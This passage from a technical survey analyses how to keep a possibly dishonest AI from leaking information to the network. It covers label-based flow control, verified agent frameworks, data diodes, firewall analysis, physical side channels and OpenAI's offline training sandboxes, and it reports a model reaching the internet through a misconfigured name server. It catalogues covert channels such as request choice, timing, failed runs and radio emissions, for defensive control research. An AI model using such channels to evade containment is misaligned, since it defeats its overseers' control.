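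Nearly all these systems assume that the planning model is honest. Costa, Kim, Kolluri and their colleagues all list it as trusted, while Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures. This assumption is reasonable when the attacker is someone sending a malicious email, but each guarantee must be re-examined if the AI itself may try to send information out.

The most useful property of labels still holds for AI agents, because a label doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Once an agent has read a private file, it can't remove the label by paraphrasing or encoding the contents, and nobody has to detect a hidden meaning in its output.

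Defences that judge the text are weaker in this respect. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data and can have a separate model compare the output with the protected records. When outsiders tried to trick an agent that would not leak deliberately, FlowSeal limited leakage to 0–3.3% of the sensitive items. Like a gateway's reviewer, the comparing model could miss a hidden meaning understood by the AI and an outside accomplice.

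Kim and colleagues' test is good evidence that label checks work against a hostile model. All 40 attacks failed, even though the adversary completely controlled the model's output as soon as planted text reached it. But the planted text had already made the conversation untrusted. If a conversation contains only trusted data, the policy they tested lets the model send secrets to any server. This exception follows robust declassification and assumes that a release in a trusted context is intentional.

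The exception would let a dishonest planner read a trusted private file and send its contents anywhere. Kim and colleagues suggest removing the exception if the model itself is the risk, and expect that this would lead to more approval requests. Their tests of approval used an ideal approver who always knew which calls the planted text had influenced. A real user doesn't have this information when the model is the source of the risk.

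The choice of tool calls can leak information too. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, the data that reaches the outside does not depend on secrets. However, secrets can still affect which sequence the agent chooses. For example, a planner that has read a private file may be able to send Carol either of two public documents stored in variables. Both documents pass the confidentiality check, but the choice between them can reveal one bit about the file. If outsiders can see which of eight tools the agent uses in each of 50 calls, the 8⁵⁰ possible sequences can encode up to 150 bits.

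Even an honest agent can leak information this way. In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, an outsider asked an agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, and the agent revealed the real ones by refusing to delete them. On live email and note-taking services, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked under an earlier defence, and none leaked under FlowSeal.

Costa and colleagues considered enforcing full noninterference but rejected it because it would essentially forbid an agent from making any publicly visible call after reading a secret. This restriction would ruin an office assistant, but it is reasonable for a developer who wants to isolate an AI.

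SPA's planner chooses every call before any tool runs, so it has fewer opportunities to signal what the tools find. It still sees the user's requests and could encode them in the plan. The interpreter stops if a step fails. If a secret value causes the failure, an observer expecting a later public call can learn one bit from the call's absence.

Garby and colleagues' theorem is the strongest of these results against a dishonest model. It holds for any model whose reply probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. A model that could keep notes outside the labelled conversation would violate this assumption. Within the language, the theorem covers which tools the model calls and in what order. It doesn't rule out leaks through runs that don't finish, so a system that starts 20 runs might leak about 20 bits that way. A program around the interpreter therefore needs labels or a limit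 on attempts, even if it only restarts failed runs.

None of these guarantees covers timing. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude it, and Garby and colleagues' language has no clock. A model that can delay a permitted call could therefore signal through the delay. Preventing this would require making the call on a fixed schedule, like a gateway that sends its messages in batches.

Labels also don't cover information that comes from the model itself, such as facts learned in training or a deliberate signal, because they record only what the model has read since the session began. A new conversation normally starts with the least restrictive label. But in the running example, everything the AI does must stay hidden from the network, so its conversation has to be labeled high from the start.

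In Flowsh, this would mean changing the conversation's default label and removing the exception for trusted data. The AI's requests to the public internet would then always fail. Disconnecting the machine would have the same effect with a much smaller trusted base. Labels would still be useful on the AI's side of the boundary, for instance to keep one user's files out of another user's answers.

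## Boundaries proved safe for any action the AI may take

An agent that fetches papers or books travel needs network access, so a developer can't isolate it by disconnecting it. The agent acts through an *agentic framework*, the ordinary software that receives the AI's output and carries out its requests. A framework is far smaller and more predictable than a language model, so a developer can try to prove that it stays within limits whatever the AI outputs.

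*Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, 2012) describes Quark, a web browser with a formally verified security boundary. About a million lines of untrusted code run in sandboxes and must request network connections, cookies and screen access from a small kernel. The proof covers only the kernel, which has a few hundred lines, and assumes that an attacker could take over any other part that handles content from the internet. Much the same argument would apply if the untrusted code were an AI agent instead of a hijacked browser tab.

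### An AI with no known behaviour

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the idea to agents. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI as a procedure with no code. The procedure declares only the type of value it returns, such as a request to read a file or call a tool, so a proof has to hold for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this treatment of an unknown value *havoc*.

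The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training or honesty. It also covers an AI that picks its words at random, because each run still produces some sequence of actions. Unlike Garby and colleagues, Moon and Varshney don't have to assume that the model's replies depend only on the conversation so far, but they prove a weaker property than noninterference.

### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney describe a framework as a transition system with a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions the AI can request and a set of boundary events. A *boundary event* is an effect on the outside world that the framework emits, such as a file read or a network request. A step (s, a, e, s′) means that in state s the AI requests action a, and the framework emits event e and moves to state s′. Every state must have at least one possible step for every action. If the framework refuses a request,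 it emits an event that has no effect.

The *boundary policy* Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition that each step either meets or breaks. For example, Π might require that if e is a file read, the file is in the agent's own folder.

A real framework has many details that don't matter to the policy, so the proof uses two transition systems with the same actions. M is a short abstract model, and F describes how the framework operates. Each has its own version of the policy, Π_M or Π_F. The prover chooses a relation R between the states of M and F and a relation Q between their events. F *refines* M if three conditions hold:

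- *Start*: R relates the two starting states.
- *Step*: if R relates m to f and F can take the step (f, a, e, f′), then M can take a step (m, a, d, m′) with the same action a, such that R relates m′ to f′ and Q relates d to e.
- *Policy*: for any two steps that match in this way, Π_M(m, a, d, m′) implies Π_F(f, a, e, f′).

The theorem is that if every step of the abstract model M satisfies Π_M under every sequence of actions, and F refines M, then every step of every run of F satisfies Π_F, whatever AI chose the actions.

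The proof starts with an arbitrary run of F. R relates the starting states, so M has a step that matches the run's first step and uses the same action. R also relates the states after that step, so M can match the next one. Repeating this for each later step builds a run of M with the actions the AI chose. M is safe for all sequences of actions, so each step of this run satisfies Π_M, and by the policy condition each step of the original run satisfies Π_F.

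The proof doesn't require predicting the AI's choices, because it copies them from one system to the other. Showing that M is safe doesn't require prediction either, because Dafny checks the starting state and then one arbitrary step with an arbitrary action, much like the unwinding conditions for noninterference.

### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which an agent program is a graph. Each node does one job and outputs an action that determines which node runs next. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy allows reads only inside a specified folder and calls only to tools on an approved list, and it limits the number of steps.

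Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see a program may write a specification that merely describes what the program already does, which any proof would satisfy. Moon and Varshney therefore had a model write the safety property from the interface and a template, without access to the implementation, and later stages could not weaken it. Three checks followed:

- The specification had to parse and pass type checking within 30 seconds.
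- The proof had to fail when its main supporting condition was reduced to almost nothing.
- The proof had to fail when a model inserted a plausible error.

The team used two agent programs, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. In four runs, including some without the restriction on seeing the implementation, every path through the programs passed all three checks. Dafny then accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. This is far less effort than the kernel proofs took, but PocketFlow is also a very small program.

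One accepted specification enforced no restriction. The document agent should open only documents on an approved list, but the template had fields only for file reads, tool calls and steps. The model that wasn't given the implementation recorded each document as a tool call and checked it against the list of approved tools, which is awkward but works. The model that was given the implementation left the record of tool calls empty because documents were not tool calls. The condition "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was therefore true regardless of which documents the agent opened. The specification still passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

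Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. This would catch an empty record, but not an approved list that includes the wrong tool. This policy is short enough that a person can check the list by reading it.

### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem is about events in the model. To apply it to a real agent, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as a boundary event.

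If an approved tool runs Python code that the AI wrote, and that code opens its own network connection, the framework records only one permitted tool call. The theorem is still true, but a message has reached the internet without a corresponding event. Bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system, the hardware or the parser, which turns the AI's text into a typed action, can have the same result. The parser deserves close inspection because it handles the AI's raw output before any verified code does.

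Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is right for actions that go through the interface, but a more capable AI is also more likely to find a way around it. The premise of effect exclusivity therefore becomes less safe unless something equally reliable enforces it. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, but note that companies audit sandboxes instead of proving them correct. Their example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had let programs gain extra privileges for nearly a decade. The same flaw could break effect exclusivity for a verified framework running on Linux. A verified kernel, or a separate machine whose only cable leads to the gateway, would support the premise much better.

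Research on *robust safety* helps specify what the layer below has to do. Trusted code is robustly safe if its safety properties hold even when it runs alongside arbitrary untrusted code. *The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing* (Sammler, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system call that prints a number but overflows a kernel buffer if the number is above 999. The trusted program prints only 42, but untrusted code could still cause the overflow, either by making the call itself with 1,000 or by guessing where the trusted program stores its 42 and overwriting it.

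A sandbox therefore needs *memory isolation*, which here means that untrusted code can't change the trusted program's memory, and *system call isolation*, which means that untrusted code can't make system calls directly. Sammler and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Coq that these two properties are enough to ensure that every sequence of system calls obeys the policy, whatever the untrusted code does, provided the trusted code makes no assumptions about the values it receives from untrusted code.

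Sammler and colleagues start from arbitrary code, rather than from arbitrary values as Moon and Varshney do, and show why that code can influence the outside only through values it passes to the trusted program. An agent's tools that run AI-written code should therefore be in a separate process from the framework and unable to make system calls directly. The result assumes an ideal sandbox, so someone still has to show that the real one provides both kinds of isolation.

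If untrusted code needs a system call, the trusted program can offer a *wrapper*, a function that checks the arguments before making the call. In the printing example, the wrapper accepts any value but prints only numbers below 1,000. If the argument is in shared memory, the wrapper must copy it before checking it. Otherwise, the untrusted code could change it between the check and the call. A gateway must likewise copy the AI's messages before checking them.

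The sandbox in this work lets untrusted code read the trusted program's memory. This is acceptable for robust safety, which concerns only what the program does, but it is a serious weakness when an AI may be trying to leak information. The AI could read a gateway's keys and then try to reveal them through permitted requests.

### A permitted request can still carry a message

Suppose the framework may contact only one approved host, a library of scientific papers. The policy is:

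if e is a network request, then host(e) = the library

Two runs might differ only in the AI's request, which is for paper 17 in one and paper 18 in the other. Both requests obey the policy, but the library's server receives a different number in each run, so noninterference fails. If requests also have a free-text field, such as a search box, the AI can vary the text too and still obey the policy at every step.

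Jang and colleagues recognised this limit in Quark. Its kernel fetches public web pages for a tab, and they noted that a hijacked tab could put data from its cookies into the addresses it requests. They compared this to a timing leak and did not try to prevent it. They did prove a form of noninterference between tabs, meaning that the kernel responds to one tab in the same way whatever the other tabs do.

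Noninterference also treats the AI as unknown, but it is a hyperproperty, defined by comparing two runs, whereas Π is checked at each step of a single run. Some policies are still strict enough to imply noninterference.

Let view(e) be everything the network can observe of an event e. Suppose the policy requires, at each tick t of a clock that the AI can't influence,

view(eₜ) = g(t, xₜ)

where xₜ is everything the network has sent in so far and g is a fixed function. Suppose also that the network can observe nothing between ticks. Take two runs in which the network behaves identically. At the first tick, t and xₜ are the same in both runs, so the network sees the same thing. Since the network also sends the same messages afterwards, xₜ is the same at the next tick, and so on. The policy therefore implies noninterference, although it is still a condition on single steps.

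If the policy lets the AI choose between two different observable events at the same tick, that choice can pass information to the network. The table compares four policies for requests to the library.

| Requests the policy permits | Most the library can learn from the AI's choices | Does the policy imply noninterference? |
|---|---|---|
| Any text of up to 1,000 bytes, at any time | About 8,000 bits per request, plus the timing and number of requests | No |
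| One of 16 listed requests, at any time | 4 bits per request, plus the timing and number of requests | No |
| One of 16 listed requests, exactly once an hour | 4 bits per hour | No |
| The same request, exactly once an hour | Nothing | Yes |

Replacing free text with a list of 16 requests does the most to limit how much information the AI can send. If requests must also follow a fixed schedule, the AI can send information only through its choice of request, provided the policy treats a missing request as a violation. Otherwise the AI could also signal by sending nothing, which would give it a seventeenth option.

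Messages of constant size protect against eavesdroppers on the line. If the gateway encrypts its requests, an eavesdropper can observe only their length and timing. Padding every request to the same length and sending it on schedule keeps both from revealing anything, provided the encryption is sound. But the library has to decrypt the request to answer it, so the AI's choice among the 16 still reaches it.

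Moon and Varshney's model has no clock, so it can't express the schedule. A step happens when the AI returns an action, so an AI that takes an hour to reply delays the next event by an hour. The developer would need to add clock ticks to the model and use a separate sender that never waits for the AI. The sender could take the latest approved choice from a buffer, or send a default request if the buffer is empty.

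### Proving the two properties separately

A system whose policy permits several requests can still satisfy noninterference if the software chooses among them without using anything from the AI. The developer has to prove noninterference separately from the policy.

Ricketts, Robert and colleagues built a tool, Reflex, that handles both single-run and noninterference properties (*Automating Formal Proofs for Reactive Systems*, 2014). They used it to verify small kernels for a browser, a web server and a remote-login server. One single-run rule for the remote-login kernel is that it may request a terminal for a user only after that user has given a valid password. A noninterference rule divides the components into two groups and requires that one group not affect what the kernel sends to the other.

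Reflex treats results that the kernel can't predict, such as the contents of a web page, as extra inputs. It compares only runs in which these inputs match for the protected components. So if an isolated AI can change a page on an outside server and the kernel later reads that page for another component, the AI has passed information to that component in a way the theorem doesn't cover. Ricketts and colleagues acknowledge that Reflex can't prevent flows outside its kernel.

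A compiler can also preserve single-run properties without preserving hyperproperties such as noninterference. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a study of what compiled programs guarantee when they run alongside hostile code, gives separate criteria for each. Dafny compiles the verified PocketFlow code to Python, so extending the proof to noninterference would also require checking that this translation doesn't introduce differences observable from the network.

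### How much a narrow interface costs

Rules about which actions an agent may take can be enforced with little loss of performance. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that sits between a language model and its tools and allows only calls that meet a policy written in Lean. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. The checker did not significantly change the success rate of agents that received feedback. When it refuses a call, it can search for a similar one that serves the user's purpose and supply a proof that the policy permits it.

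A machine-checked proof for a benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026) shows that seven safety conditions hold after any finite sequence of permitted actions. A language model helped write the proof, as with PocketFlow.

These results are encouraging for preventing mistakes and hijacking, because an honest agent rarely needs a forbidden call. They provide little evidence about how much usefulness an agent loses when it is prevented from sending signals. An agent limited to 16 fixed requests loses most of a search engine's value, even if it never intended to misuse the search box. Under the only policy in the table that implies noninterference, the AI has no influence on the request, so a download program on the network side could send it instead.

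Quark's history suggests that supporting useful software tends to widen an interface. Jang and colleagues considered limiting each tab to the exact site it came from, but one Gmail tab uses several Google addresses. They instead allowed every address under the same domain, then added lists of extra domains for popular sites such as Facebook, which gets some of its data from another domain. Each exception was reasonable but gave a hijacked tab more places to send data.

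With agents, the most damaging exception is a general-purpose tool. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers a shell, its guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on that shell. PocketFlow's policy limits which tools the agent calls, but not what the agent passes to them. If the approved list includes a shell with network access, the proof still succeeds even though the AI can contact any server.

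Narrow interfaces are also easier to verify. Ricketts and colleagues kept loops out of the code that handles messages, which let Reflex find its proofs automatically. In similar systems that experts had verified by hand, proofs made up more than 80% of the code. PocketFlow has four kinds of action, so its proof needed few cases. Moon and Varshney regard frameworks with dozens of kinds of action as the real engineering test.

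A developer doesn't have to make every interface narrow, however. The AI can have a shell and other powerful tools on its own machine, as long as nothing it does there affects what can be observed on the network. Restricting the AI is much harder to avoid when the task itself requires sending information out. For example, an agent booking a flight has to name two airports, and if it can choose each from a list of 4,000, every booking can reveal up to about 24 bits.

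## Separating an AI's interface from the network: a worked design

An AI that only answers its user's questions doesn't need to send anything to the network, unlike an agent that books flights. Its developer can therefore aim for the policy in the five-domain example, under which nothing on the AI's side affects what the network observes. That policy permits direct influence in six of the 20 ordered pairs of domains and forbids it in the other 14. The developer needs a reason to believe that each of those 14 flows is impossible.

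| From | To N | To I | To A | To G | To T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, the network | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| I, the import station | No | – | Yes | No | No |
| A, the AI | No | No | – | Yes | No |
| G, the gateway | No | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| T, the user's terminal | No | No | No | Yes | – |

The prohibitions in the "To N" column most directly keep the AI's information off the network. The other ten keep information on its approved route, and some also add a second barrier against leaks.

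### Five domains on four machines

N is an ordinary computer with internet access that downloads material for the AI. The import station is a separate small computer. The AI runs on dedicated servers with their own accelerators, memory and drives. The gateway and the terminal's software can share one small computer, as two partitions on a verified kernel such as seL4.

The gateway and terminal can share a processor because the policy lets each influence the other. A timing channel between them wouldn't violate that policy, so seL4's unfinished proof of time protection doesn't matter here. The kernel must ensure that the AI's messages reach the terminal only through the gateway. seL4's theorem covers this if only the gateway's partition can access the AI's cable, because access rights determine the flow policy, as Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* explains.

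The theorem also assumes that no device reads or writes memory by itself. A serial line, which the processor can operate byte by byte, meets that condition. At a common speed of 115,200 bits per second, it carries about 11,500 characters a second, which is enough for text. Another serial line can connect a text terminal. A graphical display normally reads memory directly, so it would add hardware to the trusted base.

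| Forbidden flow | What blocks it | How the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| I → N | A one-way link, the outer diode | Inspection of its parts, measurement of any light coming back |
| A → I | A one-way link, the inner diode | The same |
| A → N, G → N, T → N | No cable, plus distance, shielding and power filters | Inspection, measurement, and configuration analysis of any shared switch |
| N → A, N → G, N → T | No cable that bypasses the import station | Inspection |
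| I → G, I → T | No cable from the import station except to the AI | Inspection |
| G → I, T → I | No cable | Inspection |
| A → T, T → A | The kernel's partitions | Proof, plus inspection of its assumptions |

Proof covers only two of the 14 flows, and neither leads to the network. By design, the boundary with the network consists only of things a person can look at.

### One-way links

A *data diode* is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a typical one, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so even software that an attacker completely controls can't send anything back through the fibre. The two sides need separate power supplies, since a shared one would be another connection between them.

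The outer diode leads from N to the import station, and the inner diode leads from the import station to the AI. A message from the AI would have to pass backwards through both diodes to reach N by this route. The import station's software therefore needs no proof of confidentiality. A hostile web page that took over the station could feed the AI false material, but it couldn't send anything back to N.

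The missing return path makes transfers less reliable. In an ordinary internet transfer, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats what has not. Over a diode, the sender doesn't learn that a packet went missing, or even that the receiver is switched off. Suppose a file consists of a million packets and the link loses one packet in a million. The chance that the whole file arrives is

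(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If the sender transmits everything twice and the losses are independent, each packet has a 10⁻¹² chance of being lost both times, and the chance of an incomplete file falls to about one in a million. This uses twice the capacity, though error-correcting codes can achieve a similar result with less repetition. In practice, losses often come in bursts, because a receiver that falls behind drops many packets in a row. The sender therefore has to stay below the receiver's slowest speed and space out the repeats.

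The import station can detect a damaged file from its checksum, a short number computed from the contents, but it can't send a request for another copy. If an operator phones a colleague to request one, that call is a flow from I to N. It is safer for N to repeat every delivery on a fixed timetable.

In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a compromise called the *pump*. It stores data from the low side, passes it to the high side, and sends confirmations back to the low side after random delays based on the high side's recent average speed. Transfers become reliable, but the high side can still influence the delays a little. The resulting channel may be tolerable for protecting a large file, but the pump is a poor choice against an AI that might need to send only one bit.

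### A stored web in place of a live one

A read-only connection to the web still sends information out, because every read begins with a request that reveals which page the AI chose and when. Routing requests through the import station doesn't help if the station fetches whatever page the AI asks for, since it then passes on the same choice.

Somebody chooses the contents of a stored copy before the AI starts work, so the AI can read any number of pages, in any order, without changing what N observes. This holds only if later updates don't depend on the AI either. Refreshing a fixed list of sites every Sunday reveals nothing about the AI's activity. But if a person who has been talking to the AI picks the next delivery from 1,000 ready-made collections, that choice can carry up to 10 bits.

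OpenAI now trains its frontier models this way. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company saved and indexed a large amount of web content so models can practise searching and browsing offline. The models can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer, within each task's limits. On Linux, the code runs in a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. Firewalls and identity controls limit what the physical server can reach.

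To test that outermost layer, OpenAI built a replica and gave its agents full control of the host machine, along with source code and configuration files. The test therefore began with the sandbox already broken and the monitoring bypassed. This is sensible because testing all the layers together can hide a weak outer layer behind a strong inner one.

OpenAI acknowledges that the environment has limits, including some outside connections kept for performance measurements, logs and identity management. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss, but that the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. OpenAI also distinguishes these research environments from the settings in which customers use its released models. Constantin adds that Anthropic cut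 live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October 2026, but we can't infer from this how its models reach the internet elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough to interrupt a theft of weights, but a channel of 1 bit per second can carry 35 bits in that time, more than the 20 needed to identify one page among a million.

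A stored page also can't accept a login or take an order. WebArena, an independent research project that 凤凰网 describes, avoids this problem by providing working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites that a developer can run locally. An agent told to create a software repository there creates one, and the test checks that it exists. Such sites could run entirely inside the AI's domain, but neither they nor stored pages can supply the latest news.

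### Shared services belong in the policy

A firewall that blocks every web page can still leave routes out through background services. For example, a computer finds a site's address by sending the site's name to a name server, which often forwards the request to other servers on the internet. According to Constantin, an OpenAI model got online during training on 20 September 2026 through a badly configured name server, and the company paused its top training work for 11 days.

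*Package mirrors*, which store copies of software libraries, can have the same problem. Some download a library only when somebody first asks for it. With 500,000 libraries to choose from, that first request can reveal up to 19 bits to the outside.

The flow policy therefore has to list each service as a domain with its own arrows. Suppose the AI can query a name server D, and D can query the network. The arrows A → D and D → N form a path from the AI to the network, even though the entry for A → N in the table of permitted flows is "No".

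| Service | Outward flow to look for | Arrangement that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Name server | It forwards questions to the internet | A fixed list of names on the AI's side |
| Package mirror | It downloads libraries on request | A complete copy, delivered through the import station |
| Clock | The AI's machines request the time | A time signal that only comes in |
| Logs and measurements | They carry text that the AI wrote | Storage and staff on the AI's side |
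| Identity management | An outside server checks each login | Separate accounts on the AI's side |
| Remote maintenance | Servers have a second port on the company's network | A separate maintenance network inside the boundary |

OpenAI's reasons for keeping outside connections include logging and identity management. A developer with one server room could move both inside, but this is probably much harder for a company that supervises a large research cluster from central systems. Monitoring alarms would also have to ring only inside the room, because if the AI can trigger an alarm that somebody on the network can notice, it can send at least one bit.

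### What configuration analysis can prove

The worked design has so few cables that a person can trace them all. A large cluster may have hundreds of switches and firewalls with thousands of rules, and reading those rules one at a time is a poor way to find a mistake. In 2012, Peyman Kazemian, George Varghese and Nick McKeown described a method called *header space analysis*. A packet's header, which contains its addresses, is a string of bits. The method models each network device as a function that takes the set of headers arriving at one port and returns the sets that leave through the other ports. It follows a set of packets through the whole network. If the set that reaches the internet is empty, none of those packets can get there.

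Suppose the AI's servers have addresses starting with 10.1 and the log servers have addresses starting with 10.2. A firewall connects both groups to the internet. It applies the first rule that matches a packet and drops packets that match none.

| Rule | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1.x.x | 10.2.x.x | 514, for logs | Allow |
| 2 | 10.x.x.x | Anywhere | 53, for name lookups | Allow |
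| 3 | 10.1.x.x | Anywhere | Any | Block |
| 4 | 10.2.x.x | Anywhere | 443, for web traffic | Allow |

The tool starts with all packets from 10.1.x.x to addresses outside 10.x.x.x. Rule 1 matches none of them. Rule 2 allows those sent to port 53, so the tool reports a fault and gives an example of a packet that gets out. The developer moves rule 3 above rule 2 and runs the analysis again. Rule 3 now blocks every packet in the set, so none of them reach the internet. The result covers about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of source, destination and port, too many to test by sending packets.

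But the sender of a packet fills in its source address, so the tool should start with every packet that can enter at the AI's port, whatever its source address. This stricter analysis shows another fault in the rules, since rules 2 and 4 would allow a packet that falsely used a log server's address as its source. The firewall also needs to discard packets from the AI's port unless their source address starts with 10.1.

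After that repair, the proof is correct, but the AI's information may still get out. Rule 1 lets the AI send text to the log servers, and rules 2 and 4 let the log servers contact name servers and websites on the internet. A log server could copy the AI's text into a new packet, and the analysis would find nothing wrong because no packet travelled from the AI to the internet. The developer needs a further calculation that assumes every computer can pass on whatever it receives. That calculation finds both routes through the log servers, and the developer can then delete rules 2 and 4 or treat the log servers as a gateway.

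The same kind of calculation can find single points of failure. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had redrawn its network boundaries so that taking over one workload would not by itself give access to the internet or to internal networks. An analyst could check a version of this property by testing whether every path from a workload to the internet crosses at least two independent barriers. The tool can count the barriers but can't measure how hard each one is to break.

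Packet analysis also leaves out the timing and number of permitted packets. It can't detect a wireless card missing from the configuration or switch software that differs from the model. Somebody has to repeat the analysis whenever the configuration changes.

### Two networks at one desk

The person who uses the AI probably needs email too. Two computers, each with its own screen and keyboard, would keep the networks apart but would be annoying to use all day. A *cross domain device* lets a person use several networks from one desk and controls what passes between them.

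Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, built the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The device combines the video signals of separate computers in hardware, so that one screen can show windows from all of them. Because it merges finished images, the computers don't have to exchange data and the trusted base can be very small. A 2016 paper described an early hardware prototype. At the time, the team was working on a fuller version based on seL4. The device won two national awards in 2017.

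A kernel proof covers only part of such a device. The keyboard is harder to handle than the screen, because the secrecy of each keystroke depends on which window the user has selected. In 2016, Trustworthy Systems announced a theory for proving that concurrent programs keep data confidential when its secrecy depends on other data in this way. The theory also provides a way to check whether a compiler has introduced a timing leak. The device must also stop data from flowing back to the keyboard, since a keyboard that stores data could carry it from one computer to the other.

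In the running example, the device would join the terminal T to an ordinary computer in N. Even if the device worked perfectly, the user could read an answer in one window and type it into the next. Cross domain devices are useful to an organisation that trusts its staff but worries about its machines. When an AI may be trying to signal through its answers, keeping T and the ordinary computer in separate rooms is safer, because the user is less likely to copy an answer without thinking.

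### Power, radio, sound and heat

Computers also emit signals through physical channels other than their data cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, surveys these channels for a hypothetical AI treaty. Under the treaty, inspectors would monitor a data centre whose owner may have hidden transmitters inside it. A developer isolating an AI in its own building has an easier task, because the AI can use only the hardware already there. The table gives measured rates in bits per second unless marked as estimates, and a dash means that the survey gives no figure.

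| Channel | Ordinary hardware | Purpose-built hardware | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 close by; 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | – | Metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, jamming |
| Power lines | 1,000 | Several million (estimate) | Filters, added noise |
| Magnetic fields | 40 at 1.5 m, through a metal cage | 100 through 1 mm of aluminium | None in the survey |
| Sound in air | – | 180,000 at 6 m | Enclosure, air ducts with right-angle bends |
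| Sound in solids | – | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Air between racks, vibration mounts |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | – | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Grounding, a tank where the water falls through air |
| Heat | – | – | None in the survey |

The defences rely on a formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. An enclosure lowers S, and a jammer raises N. A sender who wants to stay hidden from sensors must lower S further. The sensors can work alongside a jammer if the jammer pauses briefly, or if they have a copy of its noise and can subtract it.

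MIRI's survey calculates that limiting communication over a 1-gigahertz frequency range to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times (62 decibels) weaker than the noise. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so a limit of 0.001 bits per second, which is a million times lower, would require about 122 decibels. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels over much of the relevant range, and a jammer 160 times as powerful as the original signal would supply the other 22. Reaching 100 decibels would be harder with an enclosure for AI racks, because it needs openings for air, power and optical fibres. Even at 0.001 bits per second, a 20-bit message would take less than six hours to send.

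The survey's target is only to limit leaks to single-digit kilobits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years, but copying a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. The survey leaves magnetic and heat channels undefended because they are slow. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a magnetic channel at 40 bits per second could still carry 20 bits in half a second.

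Its argument also relies on deterrence. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty in secret fails if inspectors catch it even once, so each extra sensor makes cheating less attractive. It is unclear whether the prospect of getting caught would deter an AI in the same way, and nobody can take back a message once it has arrived. The developer should therefore check what the hardware can transmit instead of relying on the AI to avoid the risk of getting caught.

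The most useful defence may be to keep networked devices well away from the AI. A signal from the AI can reach the network only if it is detected by such a device, for example a phone, a microphone or a computer on the same power circuit. This defence works against all the channels in the table, including those the survey leaves undefended, but it is hard to say how much distance is enough.

MIRI's survey estimates that the components would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate excludes guards and inspections. The figures come from three weeks of research. The survey recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

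### Air gap or verified shared machine

An *air gap* is the absence of any cable or radio link between two computers. The worked design comes close to one, since the two diodes are its only links on the side facing the network. The main alternative is to run every domain on one machine and trust a verified kernel to separate them.

| | Separate machines with diodes | One machine with a verified kernel |
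|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra computers, two diodes, a controlled room and staff inside it | Less equipment, but expert work to fit the software to the kernel |
| Usefulness | Runs any AI on today's accelerators, but new material arrives late | New material can arrive at once, but large models don't fit the verified configurations |
| Storage channels | Inspection of a few cables | Machine-checked proof |
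| Timing channels | No shared processor | Unfinished proof that needs suitable hardware |
| Physical channels | Distance and shielding help | The domains share a box and a power supply |
| Likely mistake | Somebody adds a cable or carries in a disk | The hardware differs from its model |

For a large AI model, the choice is easy because no verified kernel can run it yet. The comparison is closer for small components, so the design uses a verified kernel for the gateway and the terminal. A company that runs thousands of short-lived agents will probably rely on layers of ordinary isolation, as OpenAI does, and accept weaker assurance.

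A complete air gap isn't necessarily safer than a design with diodes, because people then have to carry material in by hand. A memory stick that goes into the AI's room and comes out again can carry data both ways, with far more capacity than most of the physical channels. Staff would have to remember to destroy each stick after one use, a precaution that a diode doesn't require.

### The assurance argument

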